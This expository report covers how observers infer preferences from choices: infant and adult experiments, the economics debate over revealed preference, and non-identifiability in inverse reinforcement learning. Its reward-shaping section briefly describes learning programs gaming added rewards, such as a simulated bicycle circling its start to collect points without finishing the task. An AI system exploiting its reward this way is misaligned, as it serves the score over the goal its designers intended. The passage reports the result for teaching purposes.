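Ten-month-olds did worse: they did not infer value from danger, looking about equally long (19.5 and 19.2 seconds), and they expected characters to avoid the deep trench when tested in the laboratory but not when tested at home. Liu and colleagues suggest that infants may learn about falling as they begin to stand and walk. However, the two age groups differed significantly only in expecting characters to avoid danger, not in inferring value from it.

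Danger can enter the utility formula in two ways. One is to subtract a separate term for it, as if danger were simply an unpleasant feature of the action. The other is to average over everything that might happen:

U(a) = Σ P(s | a) R(s) − C(a)

Here P(s | a) is the probability that action *a* leads to state *s*. Suppose reaching a target is worth 20 to the character, the effort of jumping subtracts 3, and one jump in ten fails. If falling into the deep trench has a reward of −50, the jump's utility is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 50 − 3 = 10. If falling into the shallow trench has a reward of −10, the utility is 14. An infant who reasons this way must think about falls that never happen. We cannot tell from the experiments whether infants do this or just treat deep trenches as bad places to jump.

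### Adults

Adults can give graded judgements, which allow a more exact test. In an experiment that Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe, adults watched an agent cross a map with two kinds of terrain, where it could pick up an orange package, a white one, or neither. From the agent's path, they judged both how costly each terrain was and how much each package was worth. The children never had to infer both together. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues report that a model that infers costs and rewards together matched the adults' answers better than models that infer only the agent's goal.

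Jern and colleagues studied effortless choices, in which the chooser gives up only the other options. They gave 43 students 47 cards, each showing a person choosing one bag of candy over others, and asked them to order the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked candy X. The researchers' model, which applies Bayes' rule to noisy choices, produced almost the same order as the students' average ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (1 is a perfect match). Another 42 students did the task with electric shocks instead of candies, judging how well each person tolerated shock X, and the correlation was 0.90.

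To test whether people need all of Bayes' rule, Jern and colleagues tried models that used only parts of it. One used only how likely the choice would be if the person liked X best. It did very badly for candies (−0.51), partly because it counts choosing X over one alternative as stronger evidence than choosing X over two. Another used only how surprising the choice was, and reached 0.74.

A more serious rival explanation is that people use rules of thumb. Social psychologists have long suggested that observers look at simple features of a choice, such as how many things the person turned down. Jern and colleagues built a model from ten such features and fitted their weights to the students' rankings. For candies, it never did as well as the Bayesian model, which had no fitted weights. For shocks, it needed only two features to do better than the Bayesian model. On choices it had not been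 fitted to, the feature model did worse than the Bayesian model (0.69 against 0.90), although a version designed to avoid overfitting did almost as well, at 0.88.

People also differed in ways the averages don't show. In the shock task, a single feature described 21 of 39 students better than the Bayesian model did, though not the same feature for all of them. Many people may therefore use shortcuts when they judge choices between bad options.

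Rules of thumb give no clear answer when they conflict. Suppose Rachel picks a bag with only candy X over two other bags with one candy each. Lee picks a bag with X and a second candy over two other bags with two candies each. Rachel's choice seems to be stronger evidence of liking X because X was all she got, but Lee's seems stronger because he turned down more candies. The Bayesian model treats Rachel's choice as slightly stronger evidence. So did the participants in a second experiment by Jern and colleagues, which replicated a 1974 finding that its discoverer, Newtson, could not explain.

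Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024), in *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*, found that people can also learn about others' preferences from how quickly they decide. They note that a choice shows which option someone prefers but little about how strongly. A fast decision suggests a strong preference, and a slow one suggests hesitation. This fits the naïve utility calculus, in which an agent wavers when two plans have nearly the same utility.

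### AI models

*From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026) tests AI models on the related skill of working out what others believe and planning accordingly. On one set of tasks, a Claude model got all the beliefs right in 895 of 900 cases presented as narratives, but planned correctly in only 582 of 900. The corresponding scores were 836 and 669 for a GPT model, and 875 and 900 for a Gemini model. The smallest model, Qwen-4B, got the beliefs right in only 26 of 895 cases. A model can thus infer beliefs well but be much worse at acting on them. These scores do not show whether a model would name Ernie's favourite treat, since that depends on weighing costs against rewards.

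Some researchers combine language models with explicit models of how agents plan. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) pairs a language model with inverse planning, which infers an agent's goals and beliefs from its actions. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) also uses models of rational agents, and cites the naïve utility calculus.

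### Are people really utility maximisers?

These experiments are evidence about how people judge others' choices. They could not show that people maximise utility, because Ernie, Cookie Monster and the jumping characters did what the experimenters made them do, and the people who chose the candies were hypothetical.

Jern and colleagues asked 30 people to compare cases where someone made the same choice once or several times. The participants took repeated choices as stronger evidence of a preference. Repetition would have added no evidence if they had assumed that people always pick the best option, so they apparently expected others to choose better options more often, but not every time. It is therefore slightly too strong to say that people see others as utility maximisers.

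Whether people maximise utility depends partly on what counts as a reward. In *Crazy for you! Understanding Utility in Joint Actions*, adults could solve a task alone or with a partner. They preferred to work together, even though the effort of coordinating reduced their individual utility. They were not maximising utility if it includes only the task's payoff minus the effort, but they may have been if they also enjoyed the company.

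Jara-Ettinger and colleagues think that common sense is right about the simple, everyday actions that even young children understand, but they do not claim that people maximise utility in general. They expect common sense to mislead us in particular ways. For example, if we assume that people plan well, we may mistake a friend's bad planning for a lack of care.

Observers' own tastes also affect their judgements. Jern and colleagues cite a study by Orhun and Urminsky (2013), who found that people's attitudes towards political candidates influenced their judgements of what other voters thought of the same candidates, even when those voters had voted differently.

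## Do choices reveal preferences by definition?

So far, this report has treated choices as evidence of what an agent values, evidence that an observer could misread. But in the strictest version of an influential tradition in economics, preferring A to B just means choosing A when B is available, so nobody can choose one thing while preferring another.

### From feelings to purchases

According to Hands, in *The Road to Rationalization*, the economists who built the first theories of demand in the 1870s thought of utility in terms of pleasure and pain. By the 1930s many economists had given up on measuring such feelings and assumed only that people rank goods from better to worse. But a ranking is still in the mind, where nobody can observe it. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson complained that explaining behaviour by utility was circular, because people were said to buy what gives them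 the most utility, and the only evidence that it does is that they buy it. He wanted to free the theory from "any vestigial traces of the utility concept" (quoted in Isaac's lecture notes).

Samuelson's theory starts from what an economist can observe: prices, a shopper's budget, and what she buys. It requires only that her choices be consistent. If she chooses A when she could have had B, she should choose B only when she can't have A. Economists call this the weak axiom of revealed preference. Suppose apples cost 1 and loaves cost 2, and she spends 10 on six apples and two loaves. Two apples and four loaves would also have cost 10, so she has revealed a preference for the basket with more apples. If the prices then swap and she has only 8 to spend, she can buy the basket with more loaves without contradicting herself, because the basket with more apples now costs 14. If she had 14 to spend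 and still chose the basket with more loaves, she would violate the axiom.

Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, describes how later economists extended the idea. Houthakker showed in 1950 that a stronger consistency condition has the same implications for demand as assuming that shoppers maximise utility. In 1967 Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of choices. Economists now use such functions to predict choices they haven't yet observed. On this approach, saying that a shopper maximises utility means only that her choices fit a ranking.

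One can use these methods without thinking that choices are the only good evidence of preferences or that preferences are just patterns in choice. Beck distinguishes these claims and calls the second behaviourism. Most of the philosophical dispute is about behaviourism.

### Consistent choices between plans

Ernie seems to violate the weak axiom, because he chose each treat once when he could have had the other. But his choices are consistent if each option is a treat combined with a climb. In those terms, he chose the banana with a short climb over the watermelon with a short climb, and the watermelon with a short climb over the banana with a tall one.

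But a ranking of plans reveals little about how much Ernie values the treats alone. A second Ernie might like watermelon (11) more than bananas (9) but find it heavy, so that having to carry it down from either box lowers a plan's value to him by 4.

| Plan | Utility for the first Ernie | Utility for the second Ernie |
|---|---|---|
| Banana, short box | 10 − 1 = 9 | 9 − 1 = 8 |
| Watermelon, short box | 7 − 1 = 6 | 11 − 1 − 4 = 6 |
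| Banana, tall box | 10 − 6 = 4 | 9 − 6 = 3 |
| Watermelon, tall box | 7 − 6 = 1 | 11 − 6 − 4 = 1 |

Both rank the four plans in the same order, so they would choose the same plan whichever ones were available. Yet one's favourite treat is a banana and the other's is watermelon. The observer could work out Ernie's tastes from his choices only because she knew that the climb was his sole cost.

A person's choices can even fit a consistent ranking that is the reverse of what they want. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, imagine someone who always picks whatever makes them least happy, perhaps because of a mental problem or a bad rule of thumb. In a milder example, someone picks candidate A over candidate B only because A's file is on top of the pile. An observer who assumed they had read both files would wrongly conclude that they thought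 A was better.

Describing Ernie's options as plans also raises the question of which details to include. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a polite dinner guest never takes the biggest apple. He takes the medium one when offered a large, a medium and a small apple, but the small one when only the medium and small are left. He violates the weak axiom if the options are described just as apples, but not if the description includes whether each apple is the biggest on offer. One could excuse any pair of choices like this, since no two situations are exactly alike, so the axiom rules something out only once somebody has decided which differences matter to the chooser. Sen (1993) concludes in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

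### The case against defining preference as choice

The philosopher Daniel Hausman has long argued that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference, notably in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000). His main objection is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Hausman's *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2023) borrows an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala. Tony and Vincent both go to Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it better than Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but wrongly thinks it is closed. In the same way, an Ernie who doesn't know about the ladder behind the curtain behaves just like one who doesn't care for mangoes.

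Berneman (2016), in *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory*, argues that choices may not reveal preferences even if we know the chooser's beliefs. Suppose an investor wants the highest return and believes that a soybean fund will pay more than an equally risky mutual fund. She may still buy the mutual fund because of an error in the order or because she acts on emotion at the last moment. Someone who knew what she believed and saw what she bought would conclude that she wants lower returns. Berneman says that her belief and preference lacked efficacy, meaning they did not cause her choice. One could reply that the purchase shows what she really believed. But then we could learn her beliefs only from her choices, so we could not take them as known when inferring her preferences.

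Sen's best-known objection concerns motives. In *Rational Fools* (1977) he distinguishes sympathy from commitment. If knowing that others are being tortured makes you ill, your concern is sympathy. If the knowledge doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, your concern is commitment. Sen writes that commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare" (quoted in *Amartya Sen's commitments*, 2012). He objects to using one ranking to represent a person's interests, welfare, moral views and actual choices. He writes that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool" (reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006).

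People may also choose as they do because others are watching. Kuran (1990), in *Private and Public Preferences*, considers someone who joins a riot against the government. Joining reveals that they would rather riot than not, which is a truism. It doesn't follow that they want a change of government, since they may simply think it dangerous not to join. Kuran defines a private preference as what someone would express without social pressure, and a public preference as what they convey to others (quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*). In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), Kuran uses this difference to explain why some revolutions surprise everyone. People who dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak. The government therefore looks secure, but its support can collapse once a minor event makes the opposition seem a little larger.

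Finally, people have preferences about things they never get to choose. Suppose two friends can each go to the café or the station. They want above all to meet, and both would rather meet at the café. Each friend's choices can show that they would rather meet than miss each other. But neither friend ever chooses between meeting at the café and meeting at the station, because neither controls where the other goes. Rubinstein and Salant use a game with this structure to show that economists need preferences that no choice in the game reveals. Without those preferences, economists could not say that meeting at the café is better for both friends.

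Hausman makes a similar point about elections, whose outcome no single voter chooses. To predict how someone will vote between two new candidates, one has to know which policies and personalities they like, not just how they voted last time.

### Preferences with the costs already included

Hausman wants economists to keep talking about preferences, and he thinks their models already treat preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations. These evaluations are comparative because they rank options, subjective because they rank the options as the agent understands them, and total because they include everything that influences the choice except the agent's beliefs and the limits on what it can do. A partial evaluation ranks options in only one respect. Jill, for example, could rank holidays by how much she would enjoy them, or by how much they would benefit her uncle. Her total evaluation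 combines these with everything else that matters to her. It need not be wise, and parts of it may rest on a whim.

On this definition, costs are already part of the preference. When the banana is on the tall box, Ernie prefers the watermelon plan, all things considered. He ranks the banana higher only as a treat. In the formula, U represents his total evaluation of a plan, and R represents a partial evaluation that leaves out the cost.

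Part of the disagreement between Hausman and Sen is about words. Peacock observes that choosing against one's preferences is central to Sen's account of following a norm. Hausman's definition of preference rules out such choices, because it counts a moral commitment that affects what someone does as part of their total evaluation. But he agrees with Sen that people don't always prefer what is best for them. In one of his examples, Abigail wants the Republicans to win the Senate even though she rightly believes this won't affect her own interests.

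Hausman argues that a good explanation of a choice shows how the person's preference between actions comes from her beliefs about their consequences and her preferences between those consequences. This is his answer to the worry that, if preferences include everything that influences a choice, it may seem empty to explain the choice by saying that the person preferred it. He notes that even a shopper chooses between purchases rather than goods alone, since she gives up money that she could have spent on something else. A purchase therefore has the same structure as Ernie's plans, with the good as the reward and the money as the cost.

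### The case for treating preferences as patterns in choice

Defenders of the behavioural view can accept that people have likes and dislikes. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues only that these are not the preferences in economists' models. In her example, she drinks coffee one morning and tea the next. Her flatmate explains that she prefers the taste of coffee but wanted to stay calm for an important meeting on the second day. Her choices would be inconsistent in a model with only the options "coffee" and "tea", so the model has to include the meeting, and probably also how good the coffee is and whether the milk is running out. Thoma doubts that people usually form attitudes to such detailed options. They have a general liking for coffee and a general wish to stay calm, and they act on whichever matters more that day. She therefore takes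 the preference for coffee on a day without meetings to be just a description of what she would choose.

This view is practical because an economist who treats preferences as patterns in choices doesn't need to know whether people choose out of habit, impulse, duty or careful calculation. Researchers have fitted the same models to the choices of rats and pigeons. The philosopher Christopher Clarke adds that "preference" is a technical term in economics and need not have its everyday meaning. Another philosopher, Kate Vredenburgh, argues that patterns can explain choices, for example by showing how a single choice fits in with many others. Thoma quotes an early version of this idea from the economist Ian Little, who compared a ranking drawn from choices to a map of England, which explains the terrain even though it is based only on that terrain.

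In another paper from 2021, Thoma replies to the objection about beliefs. She accepts that economists must describe options as the chooser sees them. Tony thought Pizza Vesuvio was closed, so it wasn't among the options he chose from, and his choice doesn't show that he likes it less. Economists would then need to know something about what people believe, but nothing about what motivates them. Hausman objects that on this account Tony and Vincent no longer make the same choice, even though an onlooker sees them do the same thing. He also asks what it means to prefer one thing to another if one has never had to choose between them. If it means that one would choose it when one believed one had the choice, he thinks the preference is a mental state.

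Beck argues that the behavioural view has no advantage over functionalism, which defines a mental state by what it does rather than what it consists of, because a functionalist can also ignore the details of how people decide. Beck also objects to Thoma's rule for describing options, which is to include any feature that would change the choice if the person believed it was present. Such a belief would change the choice, most obviously, because the person cares about the feature. Applying the rule therefore requires finding out what motivates people, which the rule was meant to make unnecessary.

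Beck also makes an argument about causes. Someone who chooses coffee over tea will normally also choose a coin toss that might win her coffee over one that might win her tea. If preferences were nothing but choices, economists who say that one preference determines the other would have to mean that one choice causes the other. But if somebody forced her to take tea in the first choice, we should expect her still to pick the coin toss for coffee, because whatever made her want coffee would still be there. It is more plausible that both choices have a common cause in her, which most people would call her preference.

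Beck's most practical argument uses another example from Guala, about a neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony gives nothing because he thinks nobody else will, and he regrets that there will be no fair. Vince gives nothing because he hates Christmas fairs. Tony's regret is a sign that he would contribute if he expected others to. A behaviourist could find this out by waiting to see what he does when the neighbours start giving, but has no obvious reason to treat the regret as evidence beforehand. This is a disadvantage for anyone who wants to predict what Tony will do, but it doesn't undermine the methods of Samuelson and Afriat, which Beck is happy for economists to use alongside other kinds of evidence.

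The behavioural view applies more widely than Hausman's. He concedes to Guala that his own account covers only humans, and that committees, animals and robots can have preferences in the sense of dispositions to choose that depend on beliefs.

### Preferences as unobserved causes

We cannot see preferences directly, but Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue that this is no reason to doubt they exist. Nobody sees electrons directly either, only their traces. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Even if economists had no evidence except choices, their theories could still be about the mental states that cause those choices.

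Dietrich and List also argue that preferences are real. In any normal science, they say, we should provisionally accept that whatever our best theories assume to exist does exist. The best theories of economic decisions assume that people have something that motivates them and something that represents the world to them, and preferences and beliefs play these roles. These theories may greatly simplify people's mental states. Dietrich and List also don't think economics reduces to the study of the brain.

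They use Sen's dinner guest to show why this matters in practice. He may be following a rule of politeness, or he may want the other guests to think well of him. Both explanations fit his choices at the table, but which one is true would affect the reasons he gave if he answered honestly, and might affect how he behaved elsewhere. If preferences were only patterns in the choices already observed, the two explanations would not conflict.

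The argument is unlikely to persuade Thoma, because she denies that the models assume anything more than patterns in choice. Even if it succeeds, it may show only that Ernie's ranking of plans is real. The two Ernies in the table share that ranking, so we would have to ask them or change the costs to find out which one likes bananas more.

### When people stop wanting what they can't have

Everyone in this dispute so far has assumed that the person choosing has a settled preference, which the choice reveals or conceals. The philosopher Jon Elster challenged this assumption in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls preferences adaptive when people unintentionally adjust what they want to what they can get.

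Suppose the mango on the high shelf was worth 20 to Ernie when he first saw it, but after months of being unable to reach it, he has lost interest and it is worth only 5. If someone now put it on the short box next to the watermelon, he would rightly take the watermelon, given what he now wants. But if mangoes stayed within reach, he might come to love them again. Calling either 5 or 20 the mango's true worth to him would be arbitrary. The reward of an outcome then depends partly on the feasible set, though the formula treats them as separate. This dependence also violates an assumption that Hausman finds in standard economic models, that a preference between two things doesn't depend on what else is available.

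Ernie might turn down the mango for other reasons. He might have come to believe that mangoes are sour, as the fox does about the grapes. His taste for sweet fruit would be unchanged, and one bite would correct his belief. Or he might still want the mango but pretend otherwise to save face, hiding a private preference of the kind Kuran describes. He might also have tried mangoes and found that he doesn't like them. Elster suggests telling adaptation from learning by whether the change in preference reverses when the options change back.

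Elster's main concern was political. If people have stopped wanting what their society denies them, their contentment is weak evidence that society treats them well. But we shouldn't ignore adaptive preferences, because everyone's wants have formed under some limits, and if Ernie has lost interest in mangoes, he would get little out of one today.

### Plans or outcomes?

Much of the dispute disappears once people say whether they mean preferences over plans or over outcomes. Kuran's rioter prefers the plan of rioting to that of staying at home, but may not want the outcome of a new government. Ernie prefers the plan that gets him the watermelon but likes the banana better as an outcome. Sen's activist prefers to act, which doesn't settle whether acting makes her better off. In each case, the defenders of revealed preference are right about the plan, and their critics are right about the outcome.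 Thoma herself expects economists to infer from patterns of choice the more general likings behind them.

Even for plans, though, a choice is not the same as a preference. Tony's choice of pizzeria misleads anyone who doesn't know his beliefs, and the investor's purchase misleads even someone who knows the investor's beliefs. The distinction also doesn't settle whether a ranking of plans causes choices or only summarizes them. Where preferences are adaptive, there may be no fixed ranking of outcomes to find.

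How much we need to know depends on the question. Ernie's ranking of plans is enough to predict what he will do when he faces the same two boxes again. But if someone moves the banana to a box of medium height, the old ranking doesn't include the new plan, so we need to know the rewards and the costs separately.

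## Can a step towards a goal be told apart from the goal?

Each of Ernie's climbs led to one treat and nothing more, but most plans are longer. When Ernie had a stool available, his best plan was to fetch it first, and someone who saw him do so might wonder whether he likes stools. Watching him climb onto it and take the banana wouldn't settle the question, since he might like both stools and bananas. Even after seeing the whole plan a thousand times, she might not know which parts he values in themselves.

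This problem arises in a general form in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which starts from a policy and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Ordinary reinforcement learning does the reverse, looking for a policy that collects as much reward as possible under a given reward function.

### A commuter at the station

Suppose a commuter can stay at home or take the train to the station in town. From the station he can walk to work or stay where he is. The payoffs are net of costs, and he doesn't discount the future, so the utility of a plan is the sum of its payoffs. The last column of the table adds 8 to the payoff for reaching the station and subtracts 8 from the payoff for whatever he does next.

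| State | Action | Original payoff | Shifted payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Stay | 0 | 0 |
| Home | Take the train to the station | −1 | 7 |
| Station | Walk to work | 9 | 1 |
| Station | Stop there | 0 | −8 |

Under either set of payoffs, taking the train and walking to work totals 8, staying at home totals 0, and taking the train and then stopping totals −1. The commuter therefore behaves the same way whichever set is true, even if he is noisily rational. With κ = 1, he takes the train about 99.97% of the time under either set and, once at the station, walks on about 99.99% of the time.

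The original payoffs describe someone who finds the train a slight nuisance and thinks work is worth the ride. The shifted payoffs seem to describe someone who loves getting to the station, gets little out of work, and can't bear to stop halfway. An observer who sees only this commute has no evidence against the second description, even though it sounds odd.

### Why IRL has too many answers

In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether one could work out what a controller was minimising by watching it act optimally. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) credits *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) with observing that the problem is ill-posed, meaning that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) calls this degeneracy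 and treats it as a key issue for all three algorithms it proposes.

Some of the surplus answers are silly. If every action in every state has the same payoff, no policy is better than any other, so whatever the agent does is optimal. (In a task that the agent can end early, like the commute, the payoff has to be zero, or the agent would have a reason to prolong or shorten it.) Another answer that always fits gives the agent a positive payoff for whatever it was seen to do and zero for anything else. On that account, the commuter likes taking trains when he is at home and walking when he is at the station, and he isn't trying to get to work.

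Ng and Russell deal with this by choosing, from all the reward functions that fit, one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. This excludes the constant function, under which all policies do equally well. But they present the rule as a heuristic, and it gives no reason to think that the agent's real payoffs are the ones that make its behaviour look most clearly right.

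Noise in the agent's choices helps more. A perfectly rational commuter always takes the train and always walks on, and he would do the same if work paid 900 instead of 9. A noisily rational commuter makes fewer mistakes when the payoffs differ more, so the frequency of his mistakes shows how large the difference is. He would choose at random if every payoff were zero, so the pattern in his choices rules that out. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves exactly what each kind of behaviour leaves open, and noisily rational behaviour leaves less open than optimal behaviour does. The observer must know how noisy the agent is, because doubling both the noise level κ and every payoff would leave her predictions unchanged.

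Noise doesn't help with the station, however, since the original and shifted payoffs predict the same mistakes at the same rates.

### One free number for every state

Cao and colleagues worked out the full set of reward functions that fit a noisily rational agent. In their model the agent earns a small bonus for acting unpredictably, and as a result it chooses by the exponential rule:

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s)) / λ)

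Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, and λ sets the amount of noise, as κ did for Ernie. V(s) is the value function, the total the agent can expect from *s* onwards. Q(s,a) is the total it can expect if it takes *a* first, which is the immediate payoff f(s,a) plus the value of wherever the action leads. Taking logarithms and solving for the payoff gives the formula in their first theorem:

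f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′) + v(s)

The term λ log π(a|s) comes from the agent's behaviour. It is close to zero for an action the agent nearly always takes and very negative for one it hardly ever takes, so it measures roughly how much worse the action is than the best one available. T(s′|s,a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, so the sum is the average value of the next state. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, shrinks later payoffs. The last term, v(s), is the value of the agent's current state.

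An observer with unlimited data can learn π and T by counting how often the agent takes each action and where it ends up. The theorem assumes that she also knows λ and γ. But she never sees v, and Cao and colleagues prove that for any function v she chooses, there is exactly one reward function that produces the observed policy and has v as the agent's value function.

To prove it, they start from the reward function that the formula gives for an arbitrary v and ask how far the agent's actual value function could differ from v. The gap in any state is a kind of average of the gaps in the states that can follow, shrunk by a factor of γ. The largest gap can't be above zero, because it can be no larger than γ times itself. By the same reasoning, the smallest can't be below zero, so every gap is zero. This argument needs γ to be below 1. For tasks that end after a fixed number of steps, such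 as the commute, Cao and colleagues give a version that works without discounting. In it, the observer knows the payoff for the final state and can again choose v freely everywhere else.

For the commuter, with λ = 1 and γ = 1, the logarithms are about 0 for taking the train, −8 for staying, 0 for walking and −9 for stopping. The value of the final state is 0. The payoffs are then, to the nearest whole number:

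| Action | Formula | v(home) = 8, v(station) = 9 | v(home) = 8, v(station) = 1 | v(home) = 0, v(station) = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | −8 + v(home) | 0 | 0 | −8 |
| Take the train | 0 − v(station) + v(home) | −1 | 7 | 0 |
| Walk to work | 0 + v(station) | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Stop | −9 + v(station) | 0 | −8 | −9 |

Setting v(station) to 9 gives the original payoffs, and setting it to 1 gives the shifted ones. The shifted payoffs make the station attractive but give it a lower value because v(station) counts only what the commuter can still collect after arriving. With the shifted payoffs, he has already collected most of the total on the way in.

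If v is zero everywhere, the rewards are the logarithms themselves. The best actions earn zero reward and all others incur a penalty, so the reward function is almost the same as the advantage. This reward function fits an agent with no foresight, which only has to avoid the penalties. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods tacitly assume such an agent.

They also show how many unknowns remain. With *n* states and *k* actions in each, a reward function consists of *n* × *k* numbers. The policy supplies only *n* × (*k* − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1 and the last one follows from the others. That leaves *n* free numbers, one for each state. The commuter's reward function has four payoffs, and the observer learns two independent probabilities, one at home and one at the station, which leaves two free numbers, v(home) and v(station).

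Cao and colleagues tested this on a randomly generated problem with ten states and five actions, so a program had to recover 50 payoffs from 40 independent probabilities. They gave the program the exact policy and workings of the environment, and started it from six random guesses. It found reward functions that reproduced the policy almost perfectly, but none was the true one. More data could not have helped, because the program already had all the information that behaviour in that environment could provide. They write that the fundamental challenge is "to disentangle immediate rewards from future rewards".

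### When the train goes somewhere else

If the observer only wants to predict the same commute, or to build a robot that copies it, she can use any reward function that fits. But if something changes, her predictions can be wrong. Suppose the line is rerouted, and the train now takes the commuter to a dead end where there is nothing to do and nothing to gain. Under the original payoffs, boarding is worth −1 and staying is worth 0, so he should stay at home. But if the observer has recorded the shifted payoffs as a list of actions, with "take the train: 7" as one entry, boarding is worth 7 and staying is worth 0, so she predicts that he will ride to the dead end.

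The formula shows that she has little evidence for that prediction. If she keeps the payoffs attached to the actions, boarding beats staying by 8 − v(station), so she will expect him to board if she has set v(station) below 8 and to stay if she has set it above 8. Nothing he did before the change is evidence of which number is right. With v set to zero everywhere, she would be even more confident that he will board than with the shifted payoffs.

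Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same failure in general terms. A simple version of their algorithm learns the advantage, which judges each action against what the best policy would do in the training environment. They call this a heavily entangled reward. In several of their experiments, a program that learnt such a reward kept mimicking the expert after the environment had changed, although this no longer achieved anything. The Lucas critique in economics raises a similar problem. Patterns in people's decisions tend to shift when the rules change, so a model that only fits the old pattern is unreliable for predicting the effects of a new economic policy.

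### Why shifting the points need not do harm

Programmers have long shifted payoffs in this way on purpose, to help a program learn faster, and a well-known theorem guarantees that a properly made shift is harmless in every environment.

A program rewarded only at the end of a long task may take a very long time to stumble on that reward, so programmers add smaller rewards along the way. This is called reward shaping, and it can lead the program to collect the smaller rewards without finishing the task. Klassen's lecture slides (2016) give the example of a bicycle that has to reach a goal. It loses 1 point for each step and earns 100 for the last one. To speed up learning, the programmer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle can gain points for ever by going back and forth. In a 1998 experiment, Randløv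 and Alstrøm rewarded a program for cycling towards a goal but didn't punish it for cycling away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

The solution given by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, is to assign a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state, and to add to each step the difference between the potentials of the states at its two ends:

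F(s,a,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If each position on the bicycle's road has a potential 3 higher than the one before, and γ is 1, a step forward still earns an extra 3, but a step back now loses an extra 3. So going forward and back loses 2 in total, as it did before the programmer added anything.

The additions also cancel over longer routes. The agent gains a state's potential when it enters and loses it when it leaves, so over a whole plan the additions sum to the potential of the final state minus that of the first. Because the final state has a potential of zero, shaping changes the total of every plan from the same starting state by the same amount, which leaves their ranking unchanged. With discounting, the extra factor γ makes the terms cancel in the same way.

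The commuter's shifted payoffs come from a potential of 8 at the station and 0 everywhere else. Any two reward functions that Theorem 1 allows for the same policy differ by a potential in this way, averaged over the states each action may lead to. The potential is the difference between their value functions, which at the station is 9 − 1 = 8 for the original and shifted payoffs.

The cancellation doesn't depend on which action leads where, so potential shaping still preserves optimal behaviour after the train is rerouted, as long as the 8 points go to whoever reaches the station. If the commuter boarded the rerouted train, he would never get there and never receive them. His reward for boarding would be −1, so he stays at home, as he should. Giving the dead end its own potential wouldn't change this. If that potential were 5, he would gain 5 on arrival and lose 5 when the trip ended.

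The earlier prediction went wrong because the observer attached the 8 points to boarding the train, when they belonged to arriving at the station. On the old line, boarding always led to arriving there. Fu and colleagues write such a payoff as r(s,a) + γΦ(T(s,a)) − Φ(s), where T(s,a) is the state that the action leads to. If someone calculates this number for each action and stores it, the stored number depends on where the action led in the old environment. If the action later leads elsewhere, the number is no longer a valid shaping of the true payoff.

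Even with payoffs attached to arrivals, though, the observer can't tell what an unfamiliar arrival is worth. She has never seen the train go to the dead end, so any payoff for that trip fits what she has seen, whether it is −1 or a million. Payoffs are also ambiguous when an action has several possible results. Suppose one train in ten breaks down. The payoff may be −1 whatever happens, or it may be 0 if the train arrives and −10 if it breaks down. The average is −1 in both cases, so the commuter behaves in the same way. If half the trains began to break down, the averages would be −1 and −5. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* includes a more general theorem. Suppose payoffs may depend on the state reached, and a new environment changes the results of an action. Then for any average payoff, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly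 and gives the action that average in the new environment.

Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that no other kind of addition is guaranteed to preserve optimal behaviour unless one knows something about the environment. In a particular environment, other changes may be harmless. A perfectly rational commuter who goes to work when it pays 9 would still go if it paid 900. But this raise is not a potential shift, and it would change his behaviour if the only way to get there were a taxi that cost 20, since he would then stay at home for 9 but go for 900.

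### Payoffs are not a list of likings

The shifted payoffs can mislead an observer even if she assigns every point to the right arrival. Suppose the trains are on strike, and a taxi from home straight to work would cost the commuter 5. Ignoring the small effort of the walk from the station, work is worth 9 to him, so he would gain 4 by taking the taxi and should take it. An observer who reads the shifted payoffs as a list of what he likes thinks work is worth only 1, so she concludes that the taxi would leave him 4 worse off than staying at home. She also concludes that a friend who drove him to the station and left him there would be doing him a great favour.

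The 1 is the payoff for getting to work from the station, after subtracting the station's 8 points, so it is a mistake to treat it as the worth of being at work. Someone who comes by taxi never received those 8 points, so there is nothing to subtract. Applying the potentials to the taxi ride gives 4 again.

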